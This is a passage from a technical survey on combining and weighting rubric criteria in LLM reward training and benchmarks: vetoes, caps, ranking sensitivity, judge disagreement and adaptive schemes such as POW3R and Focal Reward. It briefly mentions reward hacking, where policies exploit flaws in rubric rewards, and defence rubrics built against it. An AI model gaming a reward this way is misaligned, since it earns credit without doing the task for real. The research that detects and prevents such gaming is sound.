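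Two annotators checked 180 links in the graphs and judged 92% valid, but they did not look for missing links. GEAR can only reduce credit, so it cannot represent two criteria as alternatives where meeting either is enough. The benchmarks measure what ProRubric calls coverage, so the results cannot show whether GEAR prevents a fall in appropriateness. People preferred GEAR's answers to those from additive training in 73% of decided comparisons, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

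### Vetoes and caps

A veto sets the reward to zero if an answer fails a critical criterion. *CARE* (2026) uses vetoes against reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward. It multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by the verdict on every criterion that guards against a known exploit:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{i \in \text{guards}} v_i$$

*V-Rubrics* (2026) combines a veto with partial credit in training models to answer questions about images. Positive criteria add up as usual, but a confirmed pitfall removes that credit and the credit for the final answer. A deduction does not reliably remove all the credit. In the fever rubric, a complete answer that also says the fever can wait until tomorrow would score 0 under a veto, however long the rubric is. With a deduction, it loses 8 of its 12 points and still scores 0.33, and it would score higher on a longer rubric.

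Vetoes are easy to understand and audit, but they make judging errors more harmful. If a rubric has four vetoes and the judge wrongly triggers each one 5% of the time, about 19% of sound answers score zero. A badly written veto is worse, since it can reject every good answer. To guard against this, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prompts the language model writing the rubric to confirm that a reference answer meets all the essential criteria, and to treat any failure as a mistake in the rubric.

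*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025) lists several alternatives to a weighted sum, including vetoes and saturation functions. A saturation function gives diminishing credit for success on one dimension beyond a threshold. A rubric author could treat B, C and D as one dimension and cap their total at 4 points. The "emergency department now" answer would then score 5/9, or 0.56, and the other answer 4/9, or 0.44. A cap limits how much some criteria can make up for others without identifying which criteria depend on which, but the policy gains nothing from improving on the capped dimension once it reaches the cap. An answer that meets A, C and D would score as much as one that meets all four.

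To build their main veto, Huang and colleagues looked through early training runs for answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks they found, and wrote a defence rubric for later stages. They report that it prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. Their final model gained an average of 5.2 points on seven benchmarks, but this figure reflects the whole scheme, including two training stages and more than 10,000 rubrics, so it does not measure how much the vetoes or saturation functions contributed.

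### Letting the judge combine the criteria

Implicit aggregation can account for dependencies between criteria that the rubric's author never wrote down. A capable judge may mark down an answer that gives advice about thermometers in place of a referral. Implicit aggregation did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* it matched ProRubric in medicine without any regrouping. For the 8B model, it scored slightly higher on appropriateness, at 47.6 to ProRubric's 45.8.

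The drawback is that the author cannot tell from an overall rating of 6 out of 10 whether the answer failed A or D, and cannot use such ratings to calculate pass rates or effective weights. The judge may also weigh the criteria differently on different prompts. One remedy is to train with the overall rating and also ask the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion for a sample of answers. If ratings remain high while the pass rate for A falls, the judge is letting other criteria make up for failures on A.

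A scale from 1 to 10 can also hide small improvements, since two rollouts that differ only on D may get the same rating.

### Choosing a rule

The next table compares the fever scores under the rules above. In the rows with a prerequisite, B, C and D all depend on A.

| Rule | A only | B, C and D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, A worth 5 points | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, A worth 8 points | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
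| B, C and D capped at 4 points | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| A as a weak prerequisite | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1 |
| A as a strong prerequisite | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Veto if A fails | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| All criteria in one group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A weighted sum is suitable if each criterion is useful by itself and breadth is part of the goal. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of the scientific literature, the 4B model scored 62.9 with additive training and 61.1 with ProRubric. If one criterion matters more than the others and the rubric is short, raising its weight is the easiest correction and keeps the score readable.

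If a criterion has value only when the answer meets another, the rubric's author should write that condition into the criterion, and consider a graph of these dependencies if there are many. A veto is appropriate for an error that nothing else can excuse, provided the judge detects it reliably. If a long rubric mostly lists things to mention, grouping or implicit aggregation reduces the reward for reciting them. The edits that the ProRubric team made before training are an easy way to test any of these rules. The author deletes the key advice from a good answer, adds a few relevant terms, and checks whether the reward rises.

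During GRPO training, neither a strong prerequisite nor a veto teaches the policy to include A if every rollout for a prompt omits it. The prerequisite cuts all the scores to a fifth, but GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that is also a fifth as large. The advantages are the same as under the weighted sum, so the policy keeps learning about thermometers and fluids. The veto gives every rollout zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the policy recommends urgent care in 5% of its answers, only about a third of groups of eight rollouts will contain that recommendation. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with a clear referral could raise that share before reinforcement learning begins.

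The lack of a learning signal does not matter for evaluation, so a veto on A is a good choice for the fever rubric if the judge can apply it consistently.

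## Whether the same weights hold for other tasks, judges and models

Whichever rule combines the criteria, someone chose its weights with particular tasks, a particular judge and a few models in mind. Anyone who reuses the weights with other tasks, judges or models should check how much changing them affects the results.

### Testing a ranking

Suppose a benchmark measures accuracy and completeness. Model P scores 0.80 on accuracy and 0.50 on completeness, and model Q scores 0.70 on both. If accuracy has weight $w$ and completeness has weight $1-w$, P's total is $0.80w + 0.50(1-w)$, or $0.50 + 0.30w$, while Q's total is always 0.70. The models tie when $w$ is 2/3, and P leads when $w$ is larger.

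| Accuracy's share of the weight | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.70 |

If informed people would all give accuracy a weight between 50% and 60%, Q is the better model under any weight they would choose. If some would go as high as 80%, the benchmark has no clear winner until someone can defend a narrower range.

To run this test on a real benchmark, the author first lists several weightings that an informed person could defend, ideally before seeing any results. Good choices are the assigned weights, equal weights for all criteria, equal weights for all groups of criteria, and a second expert's weights. The author then computes new totals under each weighting from the stored verdicts, without running the judge again. Finally, the author counts the pairs of models that change order, calculates the swap point for each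 close pair, and reports which model, if any, leads under every weighting.

With more than two criteria, one can vary a single criterion's share and keep the others in proportion. Let $d$ be P's lead over Q on that criterion, and let $r$ be Q's lead over P on the weighted average of the rest. If both are positive, the models swap places at

$$w^* = \frac{r}{d + r}$$

For P and Q this is 0.20/(0.10 + 0.20), or 2/3. For the two fever answers, $d$ and $r$ are both 1, so A needs half the weight, which is the 7-point threshold found earlier.

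The difference between two models' totals is a weighted sum of their differences on each criterion. A model that leads another under two weightings therefore also leads under any mixture of the two, so the author only needs to test the extremes of the defensible range. A model that scores higher than another on every criterion leads under any nonnegative weights.

The swap point is an estimate. If P's true completeness were 0.47 instead of 0.50, the swap would come at 0.70, and if it were 0.53, the swap would come at 0.63. Resampling the prompts many times and recalculating the swap point each time shows how uncertain it is.

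### Korean essays

The main result of a small study of school writing holds under this test, but the order of two models changes. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and six from each of four language models. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored every essay using a 16-criterion rubric that gives 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression.

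| Source | Assigned weights | Equal weight per criterion | Equal weight per section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 75.94 | 80.66 | 81.86 |
| GPT-4o | 74.11 | 79.55 | 79.61 |
| Llama3.1 | 69.44 | 73.37 | 72.02 |
| Solar | 67.67 | 72.43 | 72.31 |
| Students | 53.44 | 55.49 | 53.51 |

Giving the three sections equal weight puts Solar ahead of Llama3.1 by 0.29 points. The two models have the same average for content, so their order depends only on organisation, where Solar is better, and expression, where Llama3.1 is better. With content fixed at 40 points, Solar moves ahead when organisation has more than about 27 points and expression less than about 33. A teacher who cares about structure could easily defend those weights. Qwen2's first place is less sensitive to the weights. If content and organisation keep their 4-to-1 ratio, GPT-4o overtakes it only when expression has more than 74% of the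 weight.

The students average less than every model in all three sections, so they rank last however the sections are weighted. Changing the weights on individual criteria could alter that, because the students outscore the models' combined average on four of the 16, including the two for creativity and one for natural Korean phrasing. Together these four reduce the models' lead by 5.04 points, while the other 12 add 23.39. Closing the gap would require multiplying the weights of the four by 4.6, which would raise their share of the total weight from 30% to about 67%.

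The evidence for the students is also less reliable. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' averaged scores was 0.82 for the total but only 0.23 for natural phrasing and 0.36 and 0.41 for the two kinds of creativity. A larger weight on these criteria would make the result depend more on the readers' disagreements.

### CogArena

The order of the models is more stable in *CogArena*, a benchmark in which AI agents take part in psychology experiments through a web browser. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four low-cost models ten times on each of ten experiments. The score combines three levels: whether the agent finished the experiment, how accurate it was compared with human participants, and whether its data show the typical patterns of human behaviour, called signatures, such as cooperating after an opponent has cooperated.

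The table gives average scores out of 100 under four weightings. Each weighting lists the weights for completion, accuracy and signatures, in that order. The last row gives the scores of a script that presses random keys. Its two middle values are calculated from the script's published scores on each task.

| Agent | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
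| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.4 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 22.8 |
| Random keys | 31.3 | 26.7 | 36.1 | 18.4 |

The four models rank in the same order under every weighting, with at least 7 points between adjacent models. But the first three weightings are similar, so most of the evidence for stability comes from the last column.

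Once the random script is included, the ranking depends on the weights. The script scores higher than Qwen under the three mixed weightings and lower when only signatures count. It finished every experiment and so got full credit for completion, whereas Qwen often stopped early. A reader would draw opposite conclusions from the first and last columns about whether Qwen behaves more like a person than random key presses do. A trivial baseline like this takes little effort to run and can reveal a weight that rewards the wrong thing.

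The choice of which sessions to count also affected the order of the models. In 83 of the 400 sessions, the agent produced too little data to test any signature, and those sessions received zero for signatures. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions in which at least half of the signature weight was testable, Qwen scored 48.3 and overtook GPT-5.4 nano at 45.7. It moved up to second place if only signatures counted. Averaging over all sessions prevents a model from gaining by abandoning hard tasks. But a model that stops early then loses points for signatures as well as completion, and changing the weights cannot separate the two losses.

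### Why a stable ranking can be wrong

Changing the weights barely changes the rankings when models that do well on one criterion tend to do well on all of them. If the criteria measure different qualities, scoring higher on all of them is good evidence that a model is better.

The criteria can also agree because they share an error. Suppose the judge likes long answers and adds $b$ to a verbose model's score on every criterion. Since the weights add up to 1, the total becomes

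$$\sum_j w_j (s_j + b) = \sum_j w_j s_j + b$$

The verbose model gains the same amount under every possible weighting, so the test of stability cannot detect the error.

Such an error could have arisen in Park and Han's study. The three readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. If those guesses influenced their scores on every criterion, reweighting would not remove the effect. Park and Han say that their checks concern stability within the sample, not validity.

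In one CogArena experiment, people watching moving dots respond faster when more of the dots move together. None of the 21 model sessions that could test this signature showed it. Fernandez and colleagues consider the software that connects the models to the browser a likely cause, because it sends single screenshots, which contain no motion. A larger weight on this signature would mostly penalise the models for a limitation of the software.

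Checking validity requires evidence from outside the rubric, such as experts' overall preferences, the results of using the answers, or the score of an answer known to be poor. For example, the MBABench-2.0 benchmark tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* that returning the starting file unchanged would generally earn about 50% of the weighted score, because many criteria concern structure and formatting. They therefore use a pass rate as their main measure, which requires every final answer to be correct and limits the number of other violations. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

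### Other models

The same weight can matter a great deal in one comparison and not at all in another. In the Korean study, correct spelling is worth 10 points. All the models' essays received full marks for it, so it has no effect on the ranking of the four models. The students averaged 5.28, however, so spelling produces about a quarter of the gap between models and students. Someone who tested the rubric only on models might conclude that the spelling weight doesn't matter, but changing it would change that gap.

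The same problem arises when a new model is much stronger than the ones used to develop the benchmark. Fernandez and colleagues ran one such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once on each CogArena task. It received full marks for completion on nine of the ten tasks, whereas the four cheaper models averaged 0.75. Completion scores would therefore barely distinguish two models of that strength, although the weight assigned to completion is the same. Even for a single model, no fixed set of points is best at every level of quality, which matters as a policy improves during training.

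A benchmark's author should repeat the sensitivity test when the range of models changes, because the earlier swap points apply to the models compared at the time, and a new pair will have its own swap point.

### Other tasks

A criterion's importance may depend on the text. An editor might want the wording of a contract left almost untouched but accept a freer rewrite of a chat message. *DSGram* (2024), an early example of weights that vary with context, scores grammatical corrections on whether they preserve the meaning, read fluently and change an appropriate amount of the text. For each sentence, a language model compares the importance of these criteria, and Saaty's method turns the comparisons into weights, as in ICW.

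Weights that differ by type of text complicate comparisons between systems. Suppose that preserving the meaning has a weight of 60% for contracts and 30% for messages. Its average weight is 45% in a test set with equal numbers of each, but 36% if four fifths of the texts are messages. A system that leads because it preserves meaning well could therefore lose its lead when the mix changes, even if the weights for each type of text stay the same. Reporting results separately for contracts and messages avoids this problem.

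Varying weights also have to earn their added complexity, which the generated weights in *RUBAS* failed to do.

### Criteria that do not apply

Weights can change from task to task even if nobody intends it. Suppose the parent of the feverish infant has already measured a temperature of 38.6 °C, so criterion D, "explains how to take a temperature", no longer applies. The rubric's author could divide the score by the remaining 10 points, which spreads the share from D's 2 points over all the other criteria. Alternatively, the author could group B and D, which both concern temperature, and fix the group's total at 5 points, so that all of D's share goes to B.

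| Where D's share goes | A | B | C | "Emergency department now" answer | Answer with B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To all other criteria | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| To B only | 42% | 42% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Spreading the share over all the criteria turns the second answer's usual lead into a tie. Keeping the share within the group preserves the lead but makes asking for the temperature count as much as recommending urgent care. Both rules are reasonable, and a reader who sees only the original points cannot tell which one the author used.

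MBABench-2.0 keeps the share within the group. Its rubric has 129 criteria in 12 categories. Of these, 93 apply to every task and 36 only to tasks that need a particular feature, such as several scenarios or a timeline. Finance experts gave each criterion a base weight $b_i$ of 12, 5, 2 or 1. Nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping what is already in the starting file have a discount factor $d_i$ of 0.35, and for the rest $d_i$ is 1. If $W_c$ is the fixed weight of category $c$ and $\mathcal{A}_c$ is the set of its criteria that apply to the task, criterion $i$ has the weight

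$$w_i = \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}_c} b_j d_j} \times W_c$$

The assumptions category always has 7% of the total. When all seven of its criteria apply, their discounted base weights add up to 11.90. The criterion that requires one date to control the whole timeline has a base weight of 5 and no discount, so it counts for 5/11.90 × 7%, or 2.94%. In a small task that doesn't need named constants, the criterion about naming them doesn't apply, and the sum falls by its base weight of 1 to 10.90. The date criterion then counts for 5/10.90 × 7%, or 3.21%, although nobody has decided that dates matter more in that task.

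This shift is small because the missing criterion had little weight. Larger shifts are possible in the structure category, where 17 of the 27 criteria apply only to some tasks. All the accuracy criteria apply to every task, so correct final answers always have a weight of 10.36%. A rubric's author can keep the weight of the most important criterion constant by placing it in a category whose criteria always apply.

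CogArena has a similar rule with a larger effect. Two of its ten experiments have no accuracy score because they mainly record preferences, so CogArena splits accuracy's 35% weight between the other two levels in proportion to their weights. This raises the weight of signatures from 50% to 77% and that of completion from 15% to 23%. The random script scores 37.8 on these two experiments, and 23 of those points are for reaching the end.

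Where weights shift in this way, testing only the extreme weightings no longer works for averages over tasks, because each task's score is divided by a different total. The author has to recompute the average for every weighting of interest. Publishing each important criterion's lowest and highest share across the tasks also helps.

### Other judges

Having a second judge grade the same answers with the same weights tests whether results depend on the judge. Poeltl and colleagues did this for 303 spreadsheets by three agents, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Fable 5.1 as the model behind the judge. The agents' ranking stayed the same on both the weighted score and the pass rate, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.90. Fable's scores were 1.9 points lower on average. Switching to Fable as the judge did not help the agent based on Fable, which trailed the one based on GPT-6 Astra by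 11.3 points under GPT-5.6 Sol and by 11.6 under Fable.

Those two agents were 11 points apart, so their order was unlikely to change. The experiment is weaker evidence that the order would hold for agents 1 or 2 points apart. When the same judge graded a single spreadsheet repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Averaging over the benchmark's 101 tasks reduces that noise to about 0.3 points, but it does not remove the effect of a judge's consistent leniency on one criterion.

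In the Korean study, the ranking of two closely scored models depended on the reader. One of the three readers scored Solar 4.0 points above Llama3.1, and the other two scored it 5.0 and 4.3 points below. Changing the weights also reversed this pair, but the margin under equal section weights was only 0.29 points. Better weights would not settle which model writes better essays while the readers disagree this much.

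Switching judges can also change a criterion's influence without changing the ranking in a small test, because each criterion's reward gain differs between judges. The author of the fever rubric should compare the two judges' verdicts on A directly instead of relying on a correlation between their totals.

### Other people's weights

People who assess the same kind of work may weight the criteria differently from whoever designed the rubric. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors, mostly in Germany, to divide 100% among the criteria for each of five thesis chapters. The researchers then compared the supervisors' average weights with the defaults in RubiSCoT, an AI system that grades theses. The average difference was 4.3 percentage points per criterion. The largest was 16 points, for how the introduction positions the thesis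 within its field, which RubiSCoT weighted more heavily than the supervisors did.

The team then had the system grade 80 theses with both sets of weights and compared its chapter scores with the supervisors' marks.

| Weights used by the system | Average deviation from supervisors' marks |
|---|---|
| System defaults | 11.18% |
| Average of all supervisors | 11.16% |
| Separate weights for bachelor's and master's theses | 11.28% |
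| Separate weights for technical and other subjects | 11.07% |
| Separate weights for four types of degree | 10.85% |

The best set reduced the deviation by 0.33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 1.26 to an increase of 0.57. Where two supervisors had marked the same thesis, their marks differed by only 4.44%. The paper does not report whether the second supervisor had seen the first one's mark. If so, the agreement would look better than it is.

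Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that people and the system interpret the criteria and the evidence differently, and that the system's scores may vary too little between criteria for the weights to matter. Simple arithmetic supports the second suggestion. If the system gives one criterion 70 out of 100 and the others 75, moving 16% of the total weight to or from that criterion changes the chapter score by only 0.8 points. An author can check this before conducting a survey by comparing the scores each piece of work receives on different criteria.

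The paper gives only average weights, so we can tell little from the results about how much the supervisors disagreed with each other. An average of 20% could mean that everyone chose 20%, or that half chose 5% and half chose 35%. If opinions are split like this, the average may represent nobody's view, and the author should test each group's weights separately. The surveyed supervisors may not be the ones who marked the 80 theses, so the study cannot show whether people mark according to the weights they state.

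### Repeated rubrics from the same model

A language model that writes rubrics may assign different weights each time. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a model that compares pairs of images. The model reads an instruction, writes a short rubric with weights that add up to 1, and uses it to score both images. The team generated five rubrics for each instruction, matched criteria that meant the same thing, and compared their weights.

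| Task | Difference in weight between matched criteria | Similarity of criteria, same instruction | Similarity, same type of instruction | Similarity, different types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 0.102 | 0.763 | 0.597 | 0.563 |
| Editing images | 0.110 | 0.800 | 0.651 | 0.612 |

Kan and colleagues describe the differences in weight, 0.10 or 0.11, as small, but they are more than a third of a typical weight. Rubrics in the training data average 3.9 criteria for generation and 3.2 for editing, so a typical weight is about 0.26 or 0.31. In the fever rubric, a difference of 0.10 would be enough to raise A from 42% of the weight to 52% and reverse the ranking of the two answers. The reported differences also exclude criteria in one rubric that have no match in another.

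These measurements don't show whether the repeated rubrics prefer the same image, which is what matters in practice. A trainer can find out by scoring a sample of answer pairs with each of the five rubrics and counting how often the preferred answer changes. If it changes often, averaging the weights of several rubrics should help, as it did for Yang and colleagues. Their pairwise method also worked with other weighting models.

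In the similarity columns, rubrics for two instructions of the same type are only slightly more alike than rubrics for instructions of different types. Most of the variation therefore comes from the individual instruction, so a rubric written for a whole type of image may fit each instruction little better than a general rubric would.

### Using one rubric for many prompts

A shared rubric fits each task less closely, but it is easier to check. HealthBench has tens of thousands of distinct criteria, too many to test the judge thoroughly on each. Every task in MBABench-2.0 draws on the same list, so Poeltl and colleagues could test the judge on all 109 criteria that need a language model's judgment. For each one, they prepared a spreadsheet that met the criterion and another that violated it. The judge graded 207 of these 218 examples correctly in all three runs. Adding a task requires deciding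 which of the 36 conditional criteria apply, but not setting new weights.

This test is fairly easy because the examples are clear. The judge missed 3.4% of the violations in the prepared examples, but 11.1% in 12 real spreadsheets that experts had also graded. An author who reuses a rubric should therefore also check a sample of answers from the new setting, even if the judge did well on every criterion before.

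*RULERS* (2026) goes further and locks the rubric. A language model first turns the written rubric into a fixed, numbered version, which the judge uses for every answer instead of reinterpreting the original text. The judge must also quote evidence that a program can verify, and a final step adjusts its scores to the scale that human graders use. On essays and summaries, this system agreed with people better than the comparison methods did, and its scores changed less when the rubric was reworded. The comparison tested the whole system, so it does not show whether locking alone improved agreement.

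Locking a rubric guarantees that two answers are scored with the same criteria and weights, but it also preserves any errors in the chosen draft. If one draft of the fever rubric gives A 42% of the weight and the next gives it 52%, locking the first would make the answer without a doctor win every time. The author should compare several drafts, look for swap points between them and ask a paediatrician about any that matter before locking one.

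## Adjusting weights as the model learns

Fixed weights that suit a task and its judge can still lose their effect as the policy changes during training. Several methods recalculate the training weights from the policy's latest rollouts. They do not change the evaluation weights, so a trainer can still compare the results with those of ordinary training.

### When weights have no effect

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the parent of the feverish infant. All four recommend urgent care (A), none asks for the temperature (B) or explains how to take it (D), and two give advice on fluids (C).

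| Rollouts | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two that meet A and C | 7/12 | +1 |
| Two that meet only A | 5/12 | −1 |

The mean score is 6/12 and the standard deviation is 1/12, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. C has only 2 of the 12 points, but it determines the whole update. The advantages would be the same if C were worth 0.1 points or 50, because the standard deviation grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between the scores. Changing the points for A, B or D has no effect either.

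Criterion A is saturated here, and B and D are dead. Each adds the same amount to every rollout's score, so that amount cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only a mixed criterion, one that some rollouts meet and others don't, can affect the update.

Reweighting cannot change what the model learns from this group. Two of the four rollouts have one pattern of verdicts and two have another, so any formula that scores the first pattern higher will produce +1 and −1. Weights start to matter when the rollouts differ on at least two criteria, because they then determine how much each difference counts relative to the others.

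### How many criteria carry no signal

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturated and dead criteria are. They sampled groups of rollouts from Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 3 12B before any rubric training. The 1,300 prompts came from HealthBench and the team's own dataset of questions about images, in which people had given each criterion 1 to 5 points. GPT-5.4-mini judged every rollout on every criterion.

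Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, and between 20% and 33% were dead. Together, these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories, such as accuracy or completeness. A criterion's assigned weight was almost uncorrelated with how much its verdicts varied, and about half of the criteria with the most points had verdicts that did not vary at all. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that all the rollouts in a group received the same verdict on a higher share of criteria in other datasets, from 52.3% to 80.5%.

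These labels depend partly on the size of the group. If a policy recommends urgent care 95% of the time, A will look saturated in 44% of groups of 16 rollouts and in 81% of groups of four. So the policy may still sometimes fail a criterion that looks saturated.

Weight on saturated and dead criteria also does less harm than these figures suggest. If half of a rubric's weight has no effect, the rewards are closer together, but GRPO restores the scale by dividing by their standard deviation. Moving that weight to the mixed criteria in proportion to their current weights would therefore leave every advantage unchanged. A method can change what the policy learns only by changing the relative weights of the mixed criteria.

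### How POW3R adjusts the weights

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, multiplies each assigned weight by a factor that depends on how much the verdicts vary. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{\sum_{j \in k} w_j f_j v_j}{\sum_{j \in k} w_j f_j}$$

where $M$ is the number of categories in the prompt's rubric, $w_j$ the assigned weight, $f_j$ the factor and $v_j$ the verdict. Every category counts equally, and the factors only move weight between criteria in the same category.

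Each factor belongs to one criterion of one prompt and starts at 1. After each epoch of training, POW3R updates it in four steps. It first calculates the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts from the pass rate $p_j$, with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero:

$$g_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j) + 0.0001}$$

Next, it divides $g_j$ by the weighted average of these values in the category, $\bar g$. It then averages the result with 1 and keeps the answer between 0.67 and 1.5:

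$$t_j = \text{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

Finally, it moves the factor a fifth of the way towards this target, so the new factor is $0.8 f_j + 0.2\, t_j$. If the judge returns a valid verdict for fewer than 12 of the 16 rollouts, the criterion keeps its old factor.

In the example with four rollouts, suppose the whole fever rubric is one category. C has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other criteria have almost none, so C's target multiplier is 1.5 and theirs is 0.67. The first update raises C's training weight from 2 to 2.2 and lowers A's from 5 to 4.67. If the pass rates stayed the same for many epochs, C's weight would approach 3 points and A's would approach 3.35. The advantages in this group would stay at +1 and −1.

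### What POW3R gained

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on the image questions and three on HealthBench. They compared POW3R with an ordinary weighted sum and with a version that gives categories equal totals but keeps every factor at 1. The scores below use the original assigned weights, regardless of the weights used in training. Each trained model's score is an average over three runs.

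| Dataset and model | Before training | Weighted sum | Equal category totals | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Images, Gemma3-4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench, Gemma3-4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

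POW3R came first in all six rows. It beat the weighted sum by an average of 2.2 points. Equal category totals accounted for 1.0 of those points, and the changing factors for only 1.2. POW3R also raised the share of image questions on which the answer met every required criterion, for example from 17.9% to 20.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

The paper's headline result is that POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons. It won 14 of the 18 on external image benchmarks, often by a few tenths of a point, and 10 of the 12 on rubric measures. The two rubric comparisons it lost were on the share of perfect HealthBench answers for Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, where it trailed by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

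Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Their figures cover only one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on image questions, and compare POW3R with whichever baseline was slower at each score. They checked the scores only every 83 steps. POW3R passed a score of 46.0 by step 83, while the weighted sum took 249 steps and the version with equal category totals took 332.

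The published settings make it hard to attribute this lead to the factors. A prompt's new factors cannot affect training until training returns to that prompt. With eight GPUs, one item per GPU and four accumulation steps, each update covers at most 32 prompts, so the first pass through the 8,000 training prompts takes at least 250 steps. During that pass, every factor is 1 and POW3R's reward equals the reward with equal category totals. Unless the implementation differs from the description, the early lead must have another cause, such as variation between runs.

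The factors also stayed close to 1. Within a category, their standard deviation averaged between 0.06 and 0.09 over training. POW3R's final scores are consistently better, but the paper doesn't establish that such mild reweighting produced the whole gain.

### Variance weighting and Focal Reward

*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) introduced discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), which follows the same idea as POW3R. According to Yazdani and colleagues, DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of the judge's graded scores across the responses.

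GRPO already gives more influence to criteria with pass rates near 50%, and weighting by variance strengthens this effect. If two independent criteria have equal weights, the formula for effective weights implies that one with a pass rate of 50% contributes 2.8 times as much to the differences between scores as one with a pass rate of 90%. Making the weights proportional to the variances raises this ratio to 21. POW3R instead uses the standard deviation, blends it with 1 and limits the result, so its effect is much weaker.

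*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to criteria that the policy still fails. Its team is different from that of *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. The judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Focal Reward first ranks the rollouts using the original weights. A rollout gains 2 points for a clear win over another rollout and 1 for a narrow win, and loses the same amounts for clear and narrow defeats.

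Focal Reward then estimates how saturated each criterion is. This saturation, $P_j$, is the average score on criterion $j$ divided by 10, with highly ranked rollouts counting for more in the average. The new weights are

$$w_j^{\text{focal}} \propto w_j\,(1 - P_j + \epsilon)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The method rescales the weights to their original total and ranks the same rollouts again. It needs no further calls to the judge, and the new weights apply at once instead of in a later epoch.

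The table applies the three approaches to the four fever rollouts, with all weights rescaled to add up to 12. The POW3R row shows the values at which POW3R's weights would settle. In the Focal Reward row, a met criterion counts as a 10, an unmet one as a 0, and every win as clear.

| Training weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| POW3R | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
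| Proportional to variance | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Focal Reward | 0 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

POW3R and variance weighting raise the weight on C, the only mixed criterion, while Focal Reward lowers it and raises the weights on the dead criteria, B and D. All four sets of weights produce the same advantages in this group. The advantages would differ if a rollout asked for the temperature, which would count as a large improvement under Focal Reward.

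Huang and colleagues tested Focal Reward by training three Qwen models with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and evaluating them on six benchmarks. They tried two versions, one starting from equal weights and the other from weights that GPT-4o proposed. The better of the two beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. Together, the two versions beat their own starting weights, held fixed, in 35 of 36 comparisons. The results have no error bars, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be chance.

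Most of the improvement within the rubrics came from hard criteria, as intended. The pass rate on criteria that the untrained model mostly failed was 5 to 10 points higher than with fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria changed by less than 1 point. Answers were also shorter, at 1,083 tokens instead of 1,351 for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts.

One ablation tested whether the weights need to keep changing. With Qwen2.5-7B, Focal Reward averaged 48.6 on the four general benchmarks, against 46.1 for fixed equal weights. Calculating the focal weights once and then freezing them lowered the average to 46.0. The gain therefore came from updating the weights as the policy changed, and starting with more weight on hard criteria was not enough.

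### Inferring quality from the verdicts

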